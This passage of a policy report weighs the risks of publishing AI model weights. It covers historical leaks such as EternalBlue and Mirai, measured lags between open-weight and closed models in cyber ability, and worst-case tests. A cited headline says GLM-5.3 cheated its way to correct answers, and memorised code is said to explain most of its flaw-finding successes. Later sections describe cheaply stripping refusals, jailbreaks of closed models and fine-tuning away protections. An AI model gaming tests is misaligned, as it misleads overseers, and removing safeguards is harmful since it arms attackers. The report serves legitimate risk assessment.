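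Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) reports that more than 400,000 computers were carrying one of the leaked tools before the first famous attack, WannaCry. WannaCry began on 12 May, 28 days after the leak. It encrypted the files on each computer it reached, demanded a ransom and used EternalBlue to spread to the next. It hit more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries, according to Virus Bulletin's *EternalBlue* (2018). The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), on the effects in Britain, gives more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

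WannaCry would have spread further if a security researcher had not activated its "kill switch" that evening. The Herald reported that English hospitals and surgeries still had to cancel almost 19,500 appointments, by the auditors' estimate, and that five hospitals diverted ambulances. The British health department later put the cost to the health service at 92 million pounds. Estimates of the worldwide cost range from hundreds of millions to about four billion dollars.

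NotPetya followed on 27 June, 74 days after the leak. It also used the leaked tools, as IBTimes UK's *Shadow Brokers EternalPulsar malware* explains, but it had other ways of spreading, so it could reach some computers with the fix installed. It started in Ukraine and destroyed data at companies such as the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the damage at about ten billion dollars.

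The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russian military intelligence for NotPetya. So the worst known damage from the leak came from states, which had skilled hackers and might have found another way to attack. Small criminal groups also used EternalBlue, but mostly to make money, for example by mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The case is better evidence that published attack code spreads quickly than that it makes a few amateurs a major threat. However, the head of the National Audit Office called WannaCry "relatively unsophisticated", which suggests that much of its power came from the leaked exploit and that a less capable attacker could have done something similar.

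The leak also shows that a fix does little until people install it. Windows users had 59 days to install Microsoft's fix before WannaCry spread. If a published AI model could find flaws and write exploits for them, the relevant delay would be the time hospitals and factories take to update their computers.

### How often do published flaws lead to attacks?

People remember Mirai and EternalBlue because of the attacks that followed. Finding out how typical they are requires looking at security flaws in general, including those nobody exploited.

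*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) reports the steepest increase in attacks after disclosure. The study used data from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software to find 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the flaws were public knowledge. Attackers exploited them for an average of 312 days before disclosure. For 15 of the 18 flaws, attacks in that period hit fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

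Some of that rise probably comes from how it was measured. The two researchers counted downloads of malicious files for the period before disclosure, but detections by antivirus software for the period afterwards, when the software could recognize the attacks. Attackers had also already exploited all 18 flaws, so these are not typical of flaws in general. But even if the true increase was a hundred times smaller, disclosure turned some narrow, secret campaigns into widespread ones.

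Most disclosed flaws have no record of being exploited. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) found evidence of exploitation for fewer than 1 per cent of about 418,000 publicly catalogued flaws. The true share is higher because some attacks go unrecorded. They also cite earlier work on about 76,000 flaws, of which roughly 4 per cent had public exploit code.

The launch of Project Glasswing in April 2026 offers a more direct test. Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own products and in open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese technology firms that had no access. The American firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, but the number that attackers exploited did not rise. The share exploited within a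 month fell by about two thirds from 1.4 per cent, mainly because the firms were finding flaws that attackers had not yet found.

This is good evidence that publishing many flaws need not help attackers, at least over a few months. However, these firms were publishing descriptions of flaws, and they were still fixing reported flaws as fast as before. Jha published a working attack tool, and nobody offered a fix with it.

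Attackers have also become less dependent on publication. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that the average time from the release of a fix to the first attack is now about minus seven days, meaning that attacks often start before there is a fix. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the same measure was 63 days in 2018. These averages can mislead, because a few long secret campaigns can pull them down and good dates are scarce. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data, about two thirds of the "exploitation" dates are the dates on which somebody added the flaw to a list. Still, if capable attackers are finding many flaws themselves, publication helps them less, and relatively more of its benefit goes to less capable attackers, who have to wait for someone else's work.

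Defenders can use published attack code too. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) presents Encore, a program that turns public demonstrations of an attack into rules for detecting it. For 33 of the 45 flaws in its tests, such a demonstration had been public for a median of 22 days before anyone published a detection rule, time that defenders could have used.

### The 1918 influenza virus and horsepox

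In October 2005 the journal *Science* published an account of how researchers working at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had reconstructed the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. *Nature* published the last part of the virus's genetic sequence the same week. Shortly before the papers appeared, the US health secretary asked a new government advisory board on biosecurity to look at them, and the board unanimously supported publication. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, said he would have published whatever the board decided, unless the government had classified the work.

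Ten days later the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy called the decision "extremely foolish" in the *New York Times*. They considered the sequence more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb, because a bomb needs rare materials and a virus copies itself. Supporters replied that scientists needed to know what had made this virus so deadly to recognise the next one and prepare vaccines and drugs. Later research in mice gave them some support, showing that the vaccine against the 2009 influenza pandemic also protected against the 1918 virus. That result also means the virus would probably be less dangerous now than Kurzweil and Joy feared, since many people have been infected with related viruses or vaccinated against them.

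The second dispute was over horsepox, a virus related to smallpox but not known to threaten people. A small team at the University of Alberta, led by the virologist David Evans, made the virus from synthetic DNA, with money from a company that hoped to develop a vaccine. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it, and most people under about fifty have never had the vaccine. Critics such as the biosecurity researcher Gregory Koblentz objected that the work made it easier for others to recreate smallpox and that its benefits were slight, because safe smallpox vaccines already existed. Evans replied that specialists had known for years that this was possible, and that governments had to face it.

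Two leading journals turned the paper down. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after its committee on research open to misuse judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. One journal's acceptance was enough to make the method public despite the two rejections, which is an example of the unilateralist's curse.

No known attack has followed either publication, though the 1918 papers have been public for 21 years and the horsepox paper for almost nine. This is somewhat reassuring, but if the yearly chance of an attack using the 1918 virus had been 3 per cent, the probability of 21 years without one would still have been about 53 per cent. The yearly chance would have had to be about 13 per cent for such a long quiet period to be really surprising, with a probability near 5 per cent. The record also doesn't show why there was no attack. Perhaps nobody had both the skill and the desire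 to carry one out, or perhaps those who considered it decided that the virus would not serve their purpose.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the value of skill

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway, certainly wanted to cause a catastrophe. It had a lot of money, its own laboratories, members with scientific degrees, and years in which the police mostly left it alone. A team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, interviewed imprisoned members and pieced together what the cult had tried.

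Aum's biological programme failed. Between 1990 and 1995 members tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, but as far as anyone knows they made nobody ill. The anthrax they released in 1993 was a strain used in animal vaccines, which does not cause the disease. The chemical programme was far more successful. Members killed seven people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, nine months before the subway attack. Danzig's team concluded that chemical weapons are generally more accessible to terrorists than biological ones, although Aum struggled with chemical weapons too. It had accidents, never got its large sarin plant working as planned, and had difficulty spreading the agent.

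Many scholars treat this as the standard example of how much tacit knowledge matters. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists, found the same problem in a programme with far greater resources. When the Soviet Union moved anthrax production to a new plant in Kazakhstan, the plant needed experienced staff from the old sites and years of further work in addition to the written procedures. The American anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, also suggest that tacit knowledge matters. The FBI concluded that the sender was a single scientist who had worked with anthrax for decades at an army laboratory. If the FBI was right, a skilled individual carried out a deadly anthrax attack after a rich organisation had failed to do so.

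The opposing view is that tacit knowledge becomes less of a barrier over time, as equipment takes over tasks that once needed manual skill, commercial kits replace homemade ingredients, and experienced people record videos or answer questions online. A World Health Organization committee that heard about the horsepox work before publication noted that it had not required exceptional skill, money or time. In a 2025 RAND paper, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued that tests of AI models had relied too heavily on the idea that weapons require tacit knowledge. They pointed to people such as Anders Breivik, who had no relevant training and learned enough from the internet to build the bomb that killed eight people in Oslo in 2011.

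The evidence on both sides has weaknesses. Breivik's bomb depended on chemistry, where Aum also had some success, so it is weak evidence about growing and spreading a pathogen. And work that seemed unexceptional to the horsepox team might defeat most other people, since Evans had spent much of his career on this family of viruses. But Aum's failure doesn't prove as much about tacit knowledge as people often suppose. The head of its biological programme had trained in virology, and anthrax is a bacterium. Using a harmless strain was an error of book knowledge that a competent adviser could have pointed out in a sentence. The problems with producing and spreading the agent seem to have had more to do with practical skill. An AI model would presumably have helped Aum most with the first kind of mistake, and it is impossible to know how far the cult would have got with the rest.

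### How terrorist groups take up new technology

Most groups are slow and clumsy with new technology. Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* describes four phases of adoption: flawed early experiments, gradual improvement, a breakthrough with a sharp rise in effective use, and a contest in which the authorities find countermeasures and the group adapts. It draws on Audrey Kurth Cronin's finding that violent extremists tend to choose technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to carry and hide, and available for anyone to buy. A published model that a hosting company sells by the token fits most of that description, while a pathogen laboratory fits hardly any of it.

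The Islamic State's drones followed the pattern. The group bought or assembled small aircraft, used them to watch its enemies and guide other attacks, and eventually dropped explosives from them, all without help from a state. Its vehicle bombs also improved through years of trial and error. Towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017 they got worse, mainly because many of the engineers who knew how to make them had been killed, though the group presumably still had the designs.

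Terrorist groups' use of AI is still at an early stage. Islamic State supporters started using it around 2023, mostly for propaganda images and translation. In June 2025 the magazine of the group's Afghan branch told readers that learning to use AI was a religious duty, then withdrew the claim. Its advice on AI showed little understanding of the technology. Broekaert and Clarke expect AI to make groups like this slightly more efficient, although it makes the worst cases worse. The history of drones suggests that a group's poor start with a technology does little to predict how the group will use it five or ten years later.

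### Which of these does an AI model resemble?

The cases divide according to how much work the recipient still has to do.

| What became public | What a user still needed | First major use by others | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai's source code | A server and moderate computer skills | Three weeks | Outages and extortion |
| EternalBlue | Other malware to combine it with | Four weeks | Billions of dollars, disrupted hospitals |
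| 1918 influenza virus | A specialised laboratory and skilled staff | None known in 21 years | None known |
| Horsepox synthesis | A specialised laboratory and skilled staff | None known in almost nine years | None known |

Code that runs without modification spreads within weeks because new users get the full benefit of the author's skill without having to learn it, whereas laboratory knowledge spreads slowly because each new user has to learn much of the skill themselves.

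A model's weights spread like code, as the leak of LLaMA showed. What people can do with them depends on the task. For computer break-ins, where the model can do the work itself, the comparison with EternalBlue is close. If anything, it understates the danger, because an exploit becomes less useful as people install the fix, while a capable model can look for another flaw. Mirai suggests one limit on this danger, since many attackers with the same model would be competing for the same weak targets, and defenders could use the model to find those targets first.

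Making a pathogen requires somebody to carry out the model's advice, so here the model is closer to the 1918 papers, though a good deal more useful than a paper. Scholars of tacit knowledge point out that a beginner can't learn from a written procedure what they are doing wrong or why their experiment failed. A model can at least attempt to diagnose these problems. Its usefulness therefore falls somewhere between that of a textbook and that of an experienced colleague, and may be getting closer to the colleague's. The historical cases can't show how close it has come, because no earlier publication could answer questions.

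These cases are also a biased sample. Histories of computer security include Mirai and EternalBlue because they did so much damage, while thousands of published attack tools did little and have been forgotten. In biology the bias may run the other way, because failed attempts can stay hidden for years. When Aum released its anthrax in 1993, people living nearby complained about the smell, but the authorities did not understand what had happened until after the subway attack. Governments have also kept secret what they regard as their most dangerous biological work, so the published cases may be milder than the ones that would matter most. No case on record comes close to a global catastrophe, so any conclusion about one has to be extrapolated from events thousands of times smaller.

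## How soon do published models match the leading closed ones?

An ability that only closed models have today will become available to everyone once an open-weight model catches up. The delay is called the lag. To measure it, researchers give many models the same test, find the earliest closed model that scored as well as a given open-weight one, and count the months between the two releases. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 passed the same threshold 4.3 months later, according to the analysis *How far behind are open models?*

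The same analysis describes a bias in the method that tends to make the lag look longer than it is. The first model to pass a threshold often does so partly by luck, and because testers usually run more closed models than open ones, that lucky early score is more likely to belong to a closed model.

### The British study

In July 2026 AISI published its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability. It tested each model on 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. A technical person without security training could usually solve the 18 easiest, while the eight hardest call for at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level as the best closed models from four months earlier, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Clark (2026), in *Import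 AI 465*, gives the gap more exactly as 4.3 months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI's other test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the leaders in cyber ability even when new, so V4-Pro's lag on this test must have been longer than the "4 to 7 months" in AISI's headline. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

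Waiting for a published model also makes an ability cheaper. On tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, and the difference is similar to the one AISI found for whole network runs.

AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It considers the network comparison weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going.

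### American and independent estimates

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combines the results of several tests into a single score. It uses a method based on item response theory, which places the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task on the same scale. On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten:

odds of solving a task = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400).

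CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates models on a point scale. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model rated 400 points higher would solve it ten times out of eleven. On this scale, GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which agrees with AISI's finding. Its overall ability was closer to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so overall it was about six months behind the leading closed models.

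The scores for individual tests, in per cent, show how much depends on which ones go into the average:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (writing exploits for known browser flaws) | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (security puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
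| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The two open-weight models scored almost as high as the leaders on the science questions, partly because every model scored near the maximum. On PortBench, which CAISI has kept private, they scored little more than half as high as the leaders.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, before Moonshot AI published its weights. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so on 20. On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average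 and the leading models reached step 28.5. But K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which Mythos Preview had been the first model to do only three months earlier.

The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters may explain K3's weak cyber results. If Moonshot trained K3 partly on Claude's answers, as an American official has alleged, the filters would have kept most offensive cyber work out of the training material. This is speculation, though it fits K3's much stronger general scores. A simpler explanation is that developers choose which skills to train. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

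That training seems to have worked. In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber tasks and put it about four months behind the leading American models (reported in Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). In October, Epoch AI used its own index of cyber tests and estimated that the same model was six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

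Irregular's results suggest an even longer lag. It gave GLM-5.3 thirteen scenarios, each an attack with several dependent stages, and the model completed three at least once. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that this was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, and that it followed a progression that began among closed models with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was eight months older than GLM-5.3. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, but the two sets of scenarios were not identical, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

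### Why the estimates differ

One reason is the choice of tests. On CyberGym, which measures how well models find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent and beat Anthropic's Fable 5, so it had no lag behind Fable 5 on that test. A model can score higher on known flaws if it has seen the code before. Irregular reviewed GLM-5.3's successes at finding flaws planted in open-source programs and found that memorised code had contributed to roughly 80 per cent of them. Closed models also draw on memorised code, so this doesn't necessarily favour either side. Still, *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Some of that difference may come from hosting companies that run open-weight models badly.

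Testers' effort and skill matter at least as much. Japan's AI Safety Institute ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 and got an average of 0.61 points out of 16, well below the older GLM-5.2. In 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never submitted its work for scoring. The institute changed three settings, mostly to do with how the software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it, and the score rose to 8.34. GLM-5.2 scored 3.37 with the new settings, and Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 5.22. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report on the tests, notes that CAISI got about 9.8 by taking the best of three tries at each task, where the Japanese institute allowed one. An attacker can adjust the settings for as long as they like, so a low score is weak evidence that a published model is harmless.

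CAISI tested the closed models with their outer filters off to measure their full capabilities, but customers normally get them with the filters on. Some of the American models in its comparison with GLM-5.3 were available only to vetted users. GLM-5.3 may therefore be four months behind the best model and still be the best one available to a criminal whom no American company would approve. For that person, the lag matters less than how much GLM-5.3 improves on what they could already use.

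Finally, open-weight models tend to do worse on long tasks. AISI put GLM-5.2's lag at about four months on short tasks and almost seven on the network. *Import AI 452* reports a lag of 5.7 months for the earlier GLM-5, based on a different method that rates models by how long a task would take a human expert. Weakness on long tasks gives some protection against people who can only start the model and wait, but much less against a skilled attacker, who can take over where the model gets stuck and then let it carry on.

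### The case of Mythos Preview

A later case offers a check on AISI's range of four to seven months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). If the range held, an open-weight model should have matched it between 7 August and 7 November. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, within that period.

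The prediction was right for writing exploits. In Anthropic's own tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On a harder internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took control of the program in 4 per cent of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent, while Kimi K3 scored zero (Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had also failed every task.

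Anthropic's researchers then used GLM-5.3 as an attacker might. The model needed less than an hour of a researcher's attention over a day to find several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into an attack that could read any file on a visitor's computer. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash started from published information about two known flaws and built a working attack in eight hours, which took 20 minutes of a person's time and cost $20.40. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but these results broadly match CAISI's.

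The prediction looks less accurate for sustained attacks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and solved a second network, which no model had solved before, in three of ten (AISI). GLM-5.3's score of three scenarios out of thirteen suggests it is much less dependable over many steps. If Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months is counted back from GLM-5.3's release, GLM-5.3 would match the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Mythos Preview also improved after April, so whether GLM-5.3 has caught up depends on which version it is compared with.

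Moonshot's later Kimi K3.1 Pro is a poor test of the rule, because Moonshot deliberately reduced its cyber training.

### What about GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. By the same rule, an open-weight model would match it between early January and early April 2027. Epoch AI's estimate would narrow this to March or early April. Anyone could then download a model able to take over a network like Zero Energy, which would fit Peter Haigh's forecast for 2027.

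AISI warns against this kind of projection. It measured the lag using open-weight models that had caught up with closed models released up to February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen, and AISI says its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. A lag in months is the time it took to match the progress of a particular period. If closed models improve twice as much in the next four months as in the last four, a follower that keeps working at the same pace will need twice as long to catch up. GLM-5.3 has since repeated part of the April jump within the time the rule predicts, which is some evidence for the rule, though from only one model.

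The lag has also varied. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones in general ability by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this range is a reasonable guide to how wrong a forecast could be. It would put a published model matching Astra between January and November 2027. This assumes that at least one developer will want to build such a model and be willing to publish it. One is enough, but any developer might decline because of the danger, because its government objects, or because it would rather sell access.

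### Biology

None of these cyber estimates applies to biology. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes biological questions, but it measured how often and in how much detail the model answered, not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive questions than the American models did. This is evidence about its safeguards rather than its knowledge of biology, because a long, confident answer can still contain errors that would ruin an experiment.

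Indirect evidence suggests that the lag in book knowledge is small. On GPQA Diamond, which includes biology, GLM-5.2 scored within about four percentage points of every closed model CAISI tested. On FrontierScience, a harder set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, it scored 74.5 per cent against 83.0 for Mythos Preview. Neither test covers making a weapon. OpenAI's o3 matched a top team of virologists on laboratory troubleshooting in April 2025. If open-weight models trailed it by fourteen months, the longest lag in Epoch AI's record, they would have reached that level by June 2026. Some published model can therefore probably give comparably good advice now, but this is an inference from general ability.

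Practical help may take longer to spread, because a model that guides someone through physical work has to understand what it sees. In one of the few public tests of anything similar, Epoch AI showed models 60 photographs of people assembling IKEA products and asked about the builds. The best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, with open-weight models about seven months behind. Furniture assembly is a crude stand-in for cell culture, where the important changes are often invisible, but the result gives no reason to think that visual skill will stay exclusive to closed models for long.

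### Time to prepare

AISI treats the lag as preparation time. While only closed models have an ability, defenders with access to them can look for weaknesses before attackers have the same help. The clearest example is Mythos Preview, which the organisations in Project Glasswing used to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They had about 20 weeks between the model's announcement and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights, more than twice as long as Windows users had to install Microsoft's fix before WannaCry.

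Several months give the makers of maintained software time to search their code with the best model available, write fixes and send them out automatically. Companies can use that time to turn off services they don't need, separate their networks and rehearse restoring their backups. Japan's AI Safety Institute proposes using tests of open-weight models to decide which fixes to install first. If a published model can write a working exploit for a flaw, a company should check whether it uses the affected product and whether outsiders can reach it. The institute has not yet tested whether this helps companies prioritize fixes better, and it warns against delaying a fix just because a model failed to exploit the flaw.

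Finding a flaw is only the first stage, however. A published fix can help attackers who see it before users receive it, as in Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox. Defenders who use the preparation time to publish thousands of fixes therefore also need to deliver them to users sooner after publication.

Many organisations cannot move that fast. Papadatos, the director of SaferAI, points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). Some equipment hardly ever receives fixes. A security specialist quoted by Sivesind gives old networked cameras, door-entry panels and building ventilation systems as examples, and adds that their owners often don't know what they have. Replacing such equipment takes years, so a lag of seven months instead of four would make little difference.

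Access to the best closed models is uneven too. Large software companies had Mythos Preview in April, while a water utility or a small hospital had to wait for others to fix the products it uses. An open-weight model may be the first strong model that defenders without early access can use freely, and attackers get it on the same day.

In biology, defenders could do much less in the same number of months. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could tighten their screening, and governments could add to their stocks of masks and existing drugs. A new vaccine would take years, so defenders would have to start work on it long before any closed model showed the ability they were worried about.

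## Can a developer publish a model without passing on its dangerous abilities?

A developer that wants to avoid helping attackers can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, or it can try to build a model that lacks the dangerous ability. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, since a model that declines to explain how to grow a dangerous virus and one that gives an explanation full of errors are both of little help. The difference matters once people have the weights, because refusal training leaves a model's abilities almost unchanged, and somebody who removes the refusals gets those abilities back. Adding an ability the model never had takes suitable data, computing power and usually some knowledge of the subject.

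### How easily refusals come off

After Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, researchers undid the safety training of its largest version with less than 200 dollars' worth of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Safety training doesn't seem to have become much harder to remove since then. In 2026 Steph Guerra and colleagues at RAND tested several open-weight models for a study of biological risks and found their capabilities comparable to those of leading closed models. Guerra calls removing the safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost", and thinks many capable actors could obtain such a model and do so.

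The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that most users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove a model's safeguards. But they don't need the skill if somebody else has already removed them. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with their safeguards removed.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* warns that models can perform measurably worse once their safeguards are stripped out, though the outcome is uncertain for the largest models. But OpenAI's researchers brought the refusal rate of one of their own models close to zero without lowering its scores on general tests. A careful expert can therefore avoid most of the loss, but an attacker who downloads an amateur's version may get a somewhat weaker model.

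Some models have few refusals to remove. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber part of the test on it. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, the model refused most of 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers used publicly known tricks to get round its refusals. But it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that didn't state such a purpose. The SaferAI and CAISI findings are compatible if GLM-5.2 mostly reacts to openly malicious wording, which a real attacker would leave out.

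SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the most cautious closed models refused almost every dangerous biology question, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Open-weight developers could train their models to refuse more, which would stop some casual misuse but do little against a group willing to spend a few hundred dollars.

Closed models have related weaknesses. Researchers have removed one closed model's protections using the retraining service its developer offered to customers. The non-profit Far.ai has also found hundreds of ways to get past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each way works on many kinds of request. Developers of closed models can fix such weaknesses when they learn of them. Open weights may make closed models easier to attack, since an attacker can study an open model in private to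 find flaws that a similar closed model shares.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

If users can remove refusals, a developer learns little about the danger of a release from how often the model refuses. The developer would learn more by retraining the model as an attacker might and then measuring what it can do. OpenAI did this in 2025 before publishing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

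Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They used the larger of the two gpt-oss models and imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software and more than a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. First they removed the model's refusals. Then they trained one version to be as useful as possible for biology, partly by making it better at using a web browser and finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. They trained another on 264 security puzzles and gave it a computer to solve them on.

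The main comparison was with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below its High threshold in both fields. The other open-weight models were DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge for biological work | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
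| Written questions about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Solving problems in unpublished procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four outside tests by SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level security puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both zero without hints | Not compared |

Much of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding web access. In cyber security, the extra training made almost no difference. The model had never refused the cyber tasks, and it mostly failed for general reasons, like managing its time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach. The researchers estimated that it would have needed 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software,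 but would risk discovery on a live network.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions that OpenAI used the results to answer when deciding whether to release the model. The first was whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach High. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High even with the company's own training methods. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI thought it would not, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025.

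The comparison with other open models probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, because OpenAI did not retrain the others. But marginal risk is an awkward basis for a release decision. If every developer may publish a model slightly better than the best available, a series of small steps can lead to a dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues make this point and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

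Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, proposed testing methods that account for what users can do with a model's weights. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one followed all four practices they looked for, and most followed none.

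### Does the developer's budget limit what others can do?

OpenAI's hypothetical attacker had much more money than nearly all the terrorists in Zhang's data, who also had nothing like OpenAI's training software and staff. The test therefore probably overestimated what a small group working alone could do in the months after the release.

OpenAI's test is much less informative about what outsiders could do over a longer period. It had to end before the release, while outsiders can keep working on the weights indefinitely, using methods that did not exist when the developer did its tests. In early 2025, for example, when Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B had been public for only a few months, the Stanford team's cheap retraining raised its score on difficult science questions by more than ten percentage points. DeepSeek got a slightly higher score by training the model on answers from R1. To estimate the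 model's worst case correctly, Alibaba would have had to anticipate one of these methods.

In a larger example, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2's base model further. GLM-5.2 had failed every task on Anthropic's harder exploit test, but within about two months Z.ai had a model that solved a few. A worst-case test of GLM-5.2 with a smaller budget or less suitable training exercises could easily have missed this potential. But OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively before its worst-case test, so further training by outsiders may have added less.

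An attacker could also use improvements that someone else paid for. A company might spend millions making a published model better at biology or security for good reasons and then publish the result. OpenAI's test is best read as a high estimate of what a small group could do alone soon after release, and a low estimate of what anyone might do with the weights over several years.

Wallace and colleagues also say they may have missed some things because their training sets were small, their agent software was simple, and they did not try to put back the dangerous text that OpenAI had filtered out before training.

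### Leaving dangerous material out

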